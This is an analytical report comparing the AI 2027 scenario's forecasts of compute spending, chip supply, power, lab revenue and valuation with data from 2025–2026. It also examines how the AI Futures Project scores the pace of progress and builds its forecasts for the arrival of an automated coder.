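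The payments due soon are the most useful to compare with the scenario. Assuming steady growth, OpenBrain would spend about $80 billion between October 2026 and September 2027. Anthropic has committed $70.7 billion for those months, which is 11% less before any additional purchases (own calculation). After that, Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. OpenBrain spends $100 billion in 2027, so the $900.9 billion in commitments does not put Anthropic far ahead of the scenario.

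## Data-center spending across the industry

Most of the money OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to compute will go to companies that build and run data centers. Dean also forecast global spending on AI data centers, the number of chips they would hold and the power they would need.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending during the year | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
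| Chips available at the end of the year, in H100-equivalents | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Power needed, in gigawatts (GW) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Actual data-center spending and chip numbers were close to the AI 2027 scenario's path at the end of 2025. In 2026 both are probably ahead of it, with spending further ahead than chip numbers.

### How Dean forecast the chip supply

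Dean based the 2.25-fold yearly growth in the world's AI computing power on two trends. Factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year, and the same area of chip would do 1.35 times as much work:

1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2.

Strictly, this is the growth in new chips, but the total grows at about the same rate because most chips in use are only a year or two old.

The 1.35 figure comes from a historical trend measured by Epoch AI. Dean checked it against Nvidia's Rubin chip, which he expected to be the standard AI chip in 2027. He projected that Rubin would do six times the work of an H100 with 2.4 times the chip area. That is 2.5 times as much work from the same area after three years, or growth of about 1.35 times a year.

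To estimate growth in production, Dean looked for the manufacturing steps most likely to limit it. AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, so he expected no shortage of silicon through 2027. Capacity was tighter in advanced packaging, which connects the processor to its memory, and in the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but divided this by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which gives growth of about 1.67-fold a year. This is close to the suppliers' own expectations, since TSMC planned to expand its packaging lines 1.6-fold a year and the memory maker SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand.

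### Total cost and yearly spending

The website's panel for 2026 shows $1 trillion of "global AI capex". This covers all the chips in use, so the closest published match is a cumulative total rather than one year's capex. Goldman Sachs's *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts cumulative AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, including buildings, which the panel leaves out. Dean's yearly spending figures, which also include buildings, add up to $1.38 trillion for 2023 through 2026, so Goldman Sachs's total is about 30% higher (own calculation).

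The panel's "capital expenditure" of $200 billion for OpenBrain is also a running total. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no matching figure because they rent most of their chips. Applying Dean's prices to Epoch AI's estimates of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 gives a total cost of about $50 billion by December 2025 (own calculation).

The panel and the supplement also differ on power. The AI Futures Project's website panel gives 38 GW for the world in 2026, whereas Dean's table in the supplement gives 29 GW. The two figures probably come from different methods. Dean's table multiplies the number of chips by the power each one needs. Elsewhere in the supplement, he estimates the leading lab's power and divides it by the lab's share of the world's compute. Dividing the panel's 6 GW for OpenBrain by 16%, the share Dean uses for early 2027, gives 37.5 GW (own calculation),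 close to the panel's figure for the world. Neither document explains the difference, so this explanation is a guess.

### Hyperscaler capex

Dean used the four largest hyperscalers' announced plans for 2025 to estimate how many chips each would buy. All four were spending well above those plans by the third quarter. The last column is calculated from their spending a year later and its growth rate, both reported in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Microsoft's figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

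| Company | Plan for 2025 | One quarter of the plan | Spending in the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $100 billion | $25 billion | $36 billion |
| Microsoft | $80 billion | $20 billion | about $35 billion |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $19 billion | $24 billion |
| Meta | $65 billion | $16 billion | $19 billion |
| Total | $320 billion | $80 billion | $114 billion |

Spending rose during the year, so a single quarter exaggerates the full-year difference. For 2024, Dean's figures for the four companies total $226 billion, while Fitzgerald's imply about $250 billion. Epoch AI says hyperscaler capex grew 70% in 2025, which would bring the total to between $385 billion and $425 billion, or 20–33% more than planned (own calculation). Microsoft's plan may not match the calendar year, because its financial year ends in June.

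The companies also raised their plans during 2026. According to Fitzgerald, the four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance in January | Guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
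| Microsoft | about $45 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total for October. The top of the range was $5 billion higher in July. Microsoft then cut its forecast by that amount because outside companies delivered data-center capacity late, not because demand had weakened.

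Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may together spend more in 2026 than their guidance suggests. To reach their forecasts, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49–59 billion. If they do, and Amazon and Microsoft repeat their third quarters, the four will spend roughly $750–770 billion in 2026 (own calculation). This total is higher than the guidance partly because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's quarterly figures for the company include finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. Finance leases also help explain why analysts' estimates are higher than the companies' guidance. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion that includes finance leases and customers' prepayments.

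### From four companies to the world

Hyperscaler capex includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its third-quarter capex, or 65% (own calculation), on its cloud business and the rest on its other businesses. Cloud data centers also run ordinary websites and databases as well as AI. By Dean's figures, AI servers made up 44% of the four companies' capex in 2024, and he expected that share to reach 57% in 2025 (own calculation).

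Epoch AI estimates that these four companies and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The rest belongs to companies such as xAI and CoreWeave, and to Chinese firms. The hyperscalers' capex excludes part of the cost of some projects built for them. Meta, for example, is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them once they open.

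Goldman Sachs adjusts for both problems. It subtracts what the hyperscalers were spending in 2022, because its analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then adds other public companies, important private ones and companies outside the United States, and leaves out finance leases where it can, because another company may already have counted the same equipment. It estimates that AI investment in 2026 will be about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The usual forecast for US hyperscalers, $794 billion, is therefore about $200 billion below the worldwide estimate and about $200 billion above the US one.

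Goldman Sachs checked the estimate with two other methods, one based on the profits of companies that supply the AI buildout and the other on government and trade statistics. Both also gave about $1 trillion. Epoch AI had written in May that AI capex would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Spending appears to be a year ahead of the scenario, which does not reach $1 trillion until 2027. It moved ahead only in 2026. Subtracting $1 trillion for that year from Goldman Sachs's cumulative $1.8 trillion leaves about $800 billion for the previous three years, almost the same as the $780 billion in Dean's table (own calculation).

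The size of the lead in 2026 is less certain, because Goldman Sachs's definition of AI investment is wider than Dean's, which counts only data centers. Goldman Sachs covers AI-related companies in general, some of them in South Korea, so its figure probably includes memory-chip factories. A narrower estimate starts from the four hyperscalers' guidance. If 57% of it goes to AI servers, as Dean expected for 2025, they will spend about $415 billion on servers. If they also account for 71% of the world's spending, the world total is about $585 billion (own calculation). That is 17% above the scenario's $500 billion, whereas Goldman Sachs's figure is 67% above Dean's total. The narrower estimate is probably somewhat low, since the 71% includes Oracle and the $415 billion does not.

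### Chips and power

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, 11% more than the scenario's 18 million. It estimates that only 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because chips take time to install. Dean's total comes from chip production, so the number sold is the better match. The 11% difference means little, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its individual estimates an uncertainty range of about 1.5-fold in either direction. Epoch AI also converts chips into H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit calculations, while Dean used a broader measure of processing performance, but the difference in method rarely changes the result much.

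The total tripled in 2025, so the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, the year's sales would add 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total to about 53 million, a third more than the scenario's 40 million (own calculation). Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power grew 2.6-fold over a year, which would give a similar total of 52 million if it held for calendar 2026 (own calculation). Li also finds that capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips improved at this work by more than their raw speed suggests.

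Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites have the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the AI compute in use. The world total in July 2026 could be well below the 44 million H100 equivalents these figures seem to imply, because some of the sites were still under construction.

Estimated power demand differs from the scenario more than the number of chips does. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly New York State's peak demand and twice the 15 GW in Dean's table. Almost all of this difference comes from the power per chip, which is 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's estimate and 0.8 in Dean's (own calculation). Epoch AI assumes that every chip runs at full power and that cooling, networking and other equipment raise the total to 2.5 times what the chips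 use. Elsewhere it says the total is typically about twice what the chips use, which would lower the estimate to 24 GW (own calculation). That is still 60% more than Dean expected, so he probably underestimated how much electricity AI data centers need.

Actual consumption is lower than these totals because some chips are idle or not yet installed. In mid-2026, Epoch AI was still comparing AI's worldwide power use to New York State's peak, although companies had bought millions more chips by then.

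The United States also has a smaller share of the world's AI compute than in the scenario. The website's panel shows 33 of the 38 GW, or 87%, in the United States in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, whose share in the scenario is 12%.

### The leading lab's share

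In the scenario, the leading lab's computing power grows 40-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, as the world's supply grows about tenfold and the lab's share of it rises from 5% to 20%. Dean's table of training runs lists the share as 9% for the second half of 2025 and early 2026, and 14% for the following year.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was almost exactly on the scenario's path for OpenBrain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which is 9% of all those sold (own calculation). In the scenario, OpenBrain has 9% of 18 million, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share higher, at 10–15%, because it counts only chips that were running.

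It is less clear that OpenAI was the leader. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million (range 1.0–2.5 million), and Anthropic had about 1.19 million. Dean partly allowed for a close race, writing that his projections for the leading company could describe any of the top one to three. He expected the largest two or three to have 15–20% each by the end of 2027.

The labs' plans for 2026 are also close to the scenario, in which OpenBrain needs 6 GW at the end of the year. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by then. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power in both 2026 and 2027, as it did in each of the two previous years, and new supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, its share of all chips sold will be about 13% at the end of 2026 and 20% at the end of 2027 (own calculation). OpenAI's own, more modest forecast is for power capacity in the "low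 double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI equates to about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from threefold. That would still put it slightly above the 10 GW that OpenBrain uses at the end of 2027.

A lab cannot raise its share of the world's compute indefinitely. Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two labs start with 20% of that compute and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than chip production. The scenario ends before OpenBrain reaches this limit, but a large part of OpenBrain's compute growth comes from its rising share.

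### Limits on supply

Dean expected a shortage of silicon to slow chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold growth a year to about 1.25-fold. The AI Futures Project now appears to expect slower growth than it did in 2025, though the evidence is second-hand. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, another AI scenario, draws on Dean's work and says the AI Futures Project had estimated 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. The forecast assumes somewhat slower growth, "in line with" forthcoming work by the project, and arrives at about 370 GW by 2031.

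Europe 2031 forecasts that yearly growth in compute will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It assumes about 700 machines by 2031. Using half of their capacity for AI would allow 390–430 GW of new compute from 2026 on, though shortages of memory and packaging would reduce this.

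The data for 2026 do not yet show such a slowdown. New computing power is still growing 2.5-fold a year. That is far below the sixfold growth of 2023, but the drop came before AI 2027 was published, and the current rate is above the one Dean assumed. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by the end of July.

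There is better evidence that supply is already short. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies HBM, one of the two bottlenecks Dean expected, as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Microsoft's late deliveries and the rise in chip rental prices are also consistent with a shortage.

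A shortage would also help explain why spending is further ahead of the scenario than the number of chips is. Dividing Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion by 33 million new H100-equivalents gives about $30,000 each, compared with $24,000 in Dean's forecast for 2026 (own calculation). Some of the gap comes from Goldman Sachs's wider definition of AI investment, and companies also pay for buildings before the chips arrive. But if chips cost more than Dean assumed, a trillion dollars will buy less computing power in 2027 than it does in the scenario.

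Data-center spending in 2027 is likely to reach the scenario's level. Fitzgerald expects the four hyperscalers alone to spend about $1 trillion, as much as the whole world spends on AI data centers in the scenario. Goldman Sachs projects that AI investment will rise from 0.9% of the world economy in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027, which is more than $1.4 trillion (own calculation), and then to only 1.4% in 2028.

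The hyperscalers have less room to fund further increases in spending from their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Even if chipmakers could supply the hardware, continued growth at this pace would depend more on borrowing or on much higher sales.

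## How the authors score the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project turns comparisons like these into a single number, the pace of progress. A pace of 100% means that events are moving as fast as in AI 2027, and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. In February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025, it put the pace at roughly 65%. In August it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

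The number compares lengths of time. If something takes six months in the scenario and eight months in reality, the pace is 6/8, or 75%:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes to reach it.

This formula is a reconstruction from the published scores and the authors' method for calculating dates. Both times start on April 3, 2025, when the AI Futures Project published AI 2027. For example, OpenBrain is worth $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, and OpenAI reached that value in October, between six and seven months after publication. Counting to the end of June gives a pace of 42–48% (own calculation), and the authors' score was 44%.

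Another method measures the actual change by a given date as a share of the change in the scenario. This suits SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix real software problems. The best score was 72% when AI 2027 came out, and the scenario has it rising to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, so the actual gain was 2.5 points out of the scenario's 13, or 19% (own calculation).

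### The scores for 2025

| Measure | Pace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | about 116% (own calculation) | OpenAI reached $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion |
| Coding time horizon | 104% or 66% | The authors had published an incorrect graph |
| Compute | mostly on pace | The largest training run may not have grown |
| Valuation | 44% | OpenAI reached $500 billion four months late |
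| SWE-bench Verified | about 19% (own calculation) | The best score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13 |
| AI software R&D uplift | 17% | The authors lowered their estimate of the starting level |

The coding time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. The score for this measure depends on which path represents the scenario. The real time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error. Their newer model would give a score between the two.

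AI software R&D uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. In the scenario it reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. Nobody can observe it directly, and the evidence conflicts. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project thinks this implies much less than a doubling for research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

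METR had not published its trial when the authors wrote AI 2027, and they now think they set the starting level of uplift too high. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for April. Starting too high can lower the score for the pace of progress. Suppose uplift rises from 1.3 to 1.5 in the scenario and from 1.1 to 1.3 in reality. Both rise by 0.2, but the real pace is scored as zero because it is measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project agreed that this arguably graded the forecast too harshly.

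In an article, the Second Thoughts blogger took the scores to mean that uplift was at 17% of the predicted level and lab revenue at 80%. Lifland replied that the 80% was an average of the revenue and valuation scores, and that revenue had been ahead of the prediction. Kokotajlo added that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, from a lower starting point. Lifland explained the 17% as a pace 17% slower than predicted, which would make the score 83%. This was probably a slip, since the authors later described uplift's pace as much slower than that of the other measures. The blogger corrected the article.

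### Averaging the scores

The February grading covers 15 predictions, seven of them about compute. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors prefer to summarize each category first and then combine the categories, which gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether they use means or medians. The higher results could come mostly from compute. If the seven compute predictions averaged 90%, for example, the other eight would average only 62% (own calculation).

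The authors give compute less weight because they are less uncertain about how much compute labs will have than about how capable it will make their AI, and because they can track capability directly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post on LessWrong illustrated the problem by quoting Scott Alexander's review of older AI forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%, which threw off the whole estimate. Someone who graded that forecast mainly on compute would have thought it was doing well.

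Averaging by category also has a drawback, because it gives the authors' rough guess about uplift far more weight than it would have as one or two of 15 predictions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that the data are poor. Most are people's own estimates, and the speedups Anthropic reported for its Claude Opus 4.6 model ranged from 30% to 700%. The category average is still the better guide to when AI will automate research, but a small change in one uncertain estimate can move it noticeably.

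### The August regrade

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published on August 16, gives a new range of 70% to 90%. The range covers different choices about which measures to include and how to average them. Uplift was again far below the other measures, partly because of the high starting estimate. The authors' largest error was on public salience, meaning how much AI is on the public's mind. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress, although they thought AI had become much more prominent over the year. Public attention does little to speed up AI research, so it should not affect a forecast of when AI will automate coding.

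Part of the rise since February may come from changes in method. The AI Futures Project dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst results. It also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is hard to determine. It left out the leading Chinese company's compute budget because it lacked data. It also estimated uplift separately for public models and for models that labs use internally. Previously, it had compared one number with both predictions.

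The pace is also an average over the whole period since April 2025, so it responds slowly when progress speeds up. A pace of 65% at the end of 2025 means that almost six months of the scenario's progress had happened by then, and 75% in mid-August 2026 means that the total had reached just over twelve. The difference is about six and a half scenario months in seven and a half real ones, or a pace of 87% for 2026 alone (own calculation). This figure is approximate because the method changed, but if progress did speed up, the overall score understates how fast it was by August.

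The authors grade the events in the story separately from the pace. They thought the section on early 2026, about coding automation, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring compute a high priority, but the authors saw no sign of this. OpenBrain also secures itself against major criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve the same security rating, since neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

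### Scoring revenue and valuation in late 2026

Anthropic's run rate in October shows how the method works for revenue. OpenBrain's run rate is $55 billion at the end of 2026, after growing from $18 billion over the year. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches $81 billion after another

ln(81/55) / ln(55/18) = 0.387 / 1.117 ≈ 0.35 years,

which is early May 2027. Anthropic reached that level on October 31, 2026. Reality therefore covered 25 months of the scenario in 19 months, a pace of 1.33 (own calculation). Deducting 8% for the share that cloud partners keep lowers it only to 1.28.

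Anthropic's run rate was 77% above OpenBrain's on that date, a lead of about six months at OpenBrain's growth rate. Treating the 77% as the difference in pace would exaggerate it, and comparing the dollars added would exaggerate it more. OpenBrain's run rate is about $8 billion in April 2025, assuming steady growth that year. By October 2026, the leading real lab had added $73 billion to that and OpenBrain adds $38 billion, a ratio of 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage increases count as equal distances, the ratio is again 1.33 (own calculation).

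The table applies the same method to other figures from late 2026 (own calculation). The calculation assumes that OpenBrain's valuation grows steadily from $1 trillion in mid-April 2026 to $2.5 trillion at the end of the year. Anthropic's valuations include all potential shares.

| Company and measure | Date in 2026 | Level | When OpenBrain reaches it | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run rate | October 31 | $81 billion | early May 2027 | 1.33 |
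| OpenAI, run rate | end of November | $50 billion | end of November 2026 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI, valuation | November 6 | $1.25 trillion | mid-June 2026 | 0.76 |
| Anthropic, valuation | November 24 | $1.5 trillion | early August 2026 | 0.81 |
| Anthropic, valuation | December 3 | $2.2 trillion | late November 2026 | 0.99 |

Averaging Anthropic's revenue and its December valuation gives a finance score of 1.16, which obscures the difference between them. Revenue was growing a third faster than in the scenario, while valuation was about on schedule. The February score of 80% obscured a larger difference. It made finance look moderately behind, when revenue was ahead and valuation was moving at less than half the scenario's pace.

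The combined score is also less stable than revenue. Using the share price of November 24 instead of December 3 would lower the combined score from 1.16 to 1.07. Counting only existing shares on December 3 would lower the valuation pace to 0.83. OpenAI's average is 0.88, so whether finance looks ahead of the scenario or behind it can depend on the choice of company alone. Anthropic is a better match than OpenAI for OpenBrain in late 2026.

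### From a pace to a date

The authors also use the pace to estimate when real events will happen, by stretching the scenario's calendar. Their main example is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which the leading lab would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For a pace of 75%, the AI Futures Project calculates

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25 ≈ 2027.6.

Here 2025.25 means the beginning of April 2025, and the scenario reaches the AC 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years, until about August 2027, which the authors call mid-2027. The table shows results for other paces, calculated for this report. The authors also give the 60% result, early 2028.

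| Pace | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 |
| 60% | early March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

The dispute over averaging matters because, in the February grading, the lowest category result (58%) and the median for single predictions (84%) lead to dates 11 months apart.

Starting the calculation in March 2027, when OpenBrain has its superhuman coder, instead of at the start of the year would move the 75% result to early November 2027 (own calculation). The earlier date is reasonable because the superhuman coder is somewhat stronger than the AC, but the scenario doesn't give the exact date when OpenBrain reaches the AC level.

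Stretching the calendar also assumes that the pace stays the same, and in February the AI Futures Project did not expect it to. At a constant 65%, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. When it adjusted for this with its mathematical model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment left out AI's help in designing better hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

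Kokotajlo gives the method little weight. In August, he set a forecast for the AC mainly with the mathematical model, then moved it one month earlier to reflect the 75% pace. Such a small adjustment seems about right, because the calculation depends so much on which measures are included.

### When the measures disagree

One multiplier is a poor summary because the measures differ widely in pace. In February they ranged from 17% to 116%, and revenue has moved further ahead since then. Putting revenue's pace of 1.33 into the date formula gives late July 2026 for the Automated Coder (own calculation). But in mid-August the authors were still forecasting its arrival, and Halstead gave a 60% chance that it would come by January 2030.

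A reader of the AI Futures Project's February post attributed the difference to adoption growing faster than capability, because businesses were buying tools that already existed. Another reader, commenting on the August post, similarly objected that a lab can sell more AI output without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders. Competition could also hold revenue down while models improve. In the exchange on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo considered revenue "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". That is a good reason to count revenue as evidence that AI is useful, but it doesn't show that revenue and coding automation will follow the same timeline.

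The blogger at Second Thoughts considered uplift the most important part of the forecast, because the takeoff in AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development. As a measure of progress toward that takeoff, the 65% figure was too favorable in February, even allowing for the authors' harsh grading of uplift. By November the evidence on uplift had changed greatly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that this puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario, or about 1.26 times the scenario's pace (own calculation).

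The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end of that range the five-month lead could disappear. The estimate also applies to only one company, and it measures a speedup in overall progress, which is broader than the software uplift the authors graded in February. But if the estimate is roughly right, the 70–90% figure from August is a poor guide to the part of the scenario that matters most for a takeoff.

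The November estimate also shows a limit that better averaging would not fix: multiplying the scenario's calendar by a number changes the spacing of its events but not their order. Being five months ahead of the scenario means that the speedup in November 2026 matched OpenBrain's in April 2027, a month after OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. If Anthropic did not yet have such an AI, it had reached the scenario's speedup before the milestone that is supposed to come first.

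## How revenue entered the authors' timeline forecasts

The AI Futures Project makes its timeline forecasts mainly with a mathematical model, and the pace score adjusts the result only slightly. The authors used revenue as a rough outside check until August 2026, when they added it to the model. By November, revenue mattered much less to their forecasts than evidence that research at Anthropic had sped up.

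The table gives the authors' medians for the Automated Coder (AC). Brendan Halstead published a forecast for the first time in August.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Role of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2025 | late 2029 | early or mid-2032 | | Separate method outside the model |
| April 2, 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | | Supporting evidence |
| August 16, 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | One of three methods inside the model |

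In December, the authors gave Lifland's forecast as mid-2032, but in April they described the same forecast as early 2032. The table has no row for the November 10 update because its forecasts are mainly for a more advanced AI.

The authors' December medians were later than when they wrote AI 2027. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one of them, evidently Kokotajlo, described his shift as roughly from 2027 to 2029. The main cause was a new model in which AI speeds up research much less before it fully automates coding. FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast and had been the most cautious participant, noted that the others had moved toward its date of 2032. In April, the authors' medians began moving earlier again.

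### A check from outside the model

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the authors compared several ways to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). One was to extend AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. They started from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and took $100 trillion as the endpoint:

ln(100,000/20) / ln(4.1) ≈ 6.0 years,

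which is around the end of 2031. New data barely change this date. The same calculation gives October 2031 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate of $29 billion at the end of 2025, and July 2031 from their roughly $131 billion at the end of October 2026 (own calculation). Combined revenue more than quadrupled in those ten months, but the method had already assumed growth of about that size.

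The authors gave this method some weight in their overall judgment but left it out of the model. Revenue trends change often, so the authors preferred to forecast what drives revenue, and they did not know what level of revenue would indicate AGI. They built the model on METR's coding time horizon instead. Kokotajlo considered revenue a decent proxy but trusted it less than the model.

Kokotajlo also said in advance that he would treat revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and a doubling or less as evidence for longer ones. The two labs' combined run rate had grown more than fourfold by October, although OpenAI's alone had grown only 2.5-fold by the end of September.

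The April forecast came long before that result. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the authors listed four reasons for moving their medians, all of them about time horizons:

- METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements.
- The authors added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
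- Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The last change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling (own calculation). Those six months are roughly a third of the move from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The authors mention revenue after listing their four reasons, as a sign that coding agents had become much more useful in practice. Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total was still growing tenfold a year. The authors wrote that their reasons "include" these four, so revenue may also have had some influence, but they did not attribute any of the change to it.

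Lifland relied on revenue more openly that spring in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts. The blogger had written that businesses find AI hard to integrate into their work, and Lifland replied that such anecdotes should carry little weight compared with the revenue trend. The blogger agreed that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it very low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied, which would be consistent with integration being difficult. Both points are reasonable, because revenue can be evidence that AI is already useful and also that benchmarks overstate how useful it is.

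### Why the authors wanted other methods

The time-horizon method depends heavily on assumptions that the data cannot settle. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model for being sensitive to one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing this parameter could move the forecast AC date from 2028 to 2049. In December, Kokotajlo had found that assuming equally difficult doublings, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his forecast AC date by five years.

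Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need, either. Kokotajlo had wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be necessary. These are about ten doublings apart, or 3.4 years at four months per doubling (own calculation).

In August the AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Each of the three methods is a way to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an AC. The model then projects when the leading lab will have an AI that capable, given the growth of the lab's computing power, its human workforce and the help it gets from AI.

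Each author weighted the three methods separately, and overall they gave uplift the most weight. They thought it was clearer what level of uplift corresponds to an AC than what level of revenue or time horizon does. They thought the main advantages of time horizon were that it is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

### From revenue to a date

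The revenue method starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The authors fitted the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer as an exponential function of ECI and found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. If *R*₀ is revenue at the present score *E*₀, revenue at a higher score *E* is

*R* = *R*₀ × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15).

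Each author then guessed how much revenue the leading lab would have when it first achieved an AC. The formula converts that amount into an ECI score, and the model gives the date when AI reaches that score. An increase in revenue from $81 billion to $1 trillion would correspond to a gain of about 16 ECI points (own calculation). The authors put the ECI at 161 in August and its growth at 15 points a year, so the gain would take about 13 months if that rate held.

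Using ECI instead of time lets the forecast account for changes in the pace of AI progress. Capability and revenue both rise later if companies build data centers more slowly, and sooner if AI speeds up AI research.

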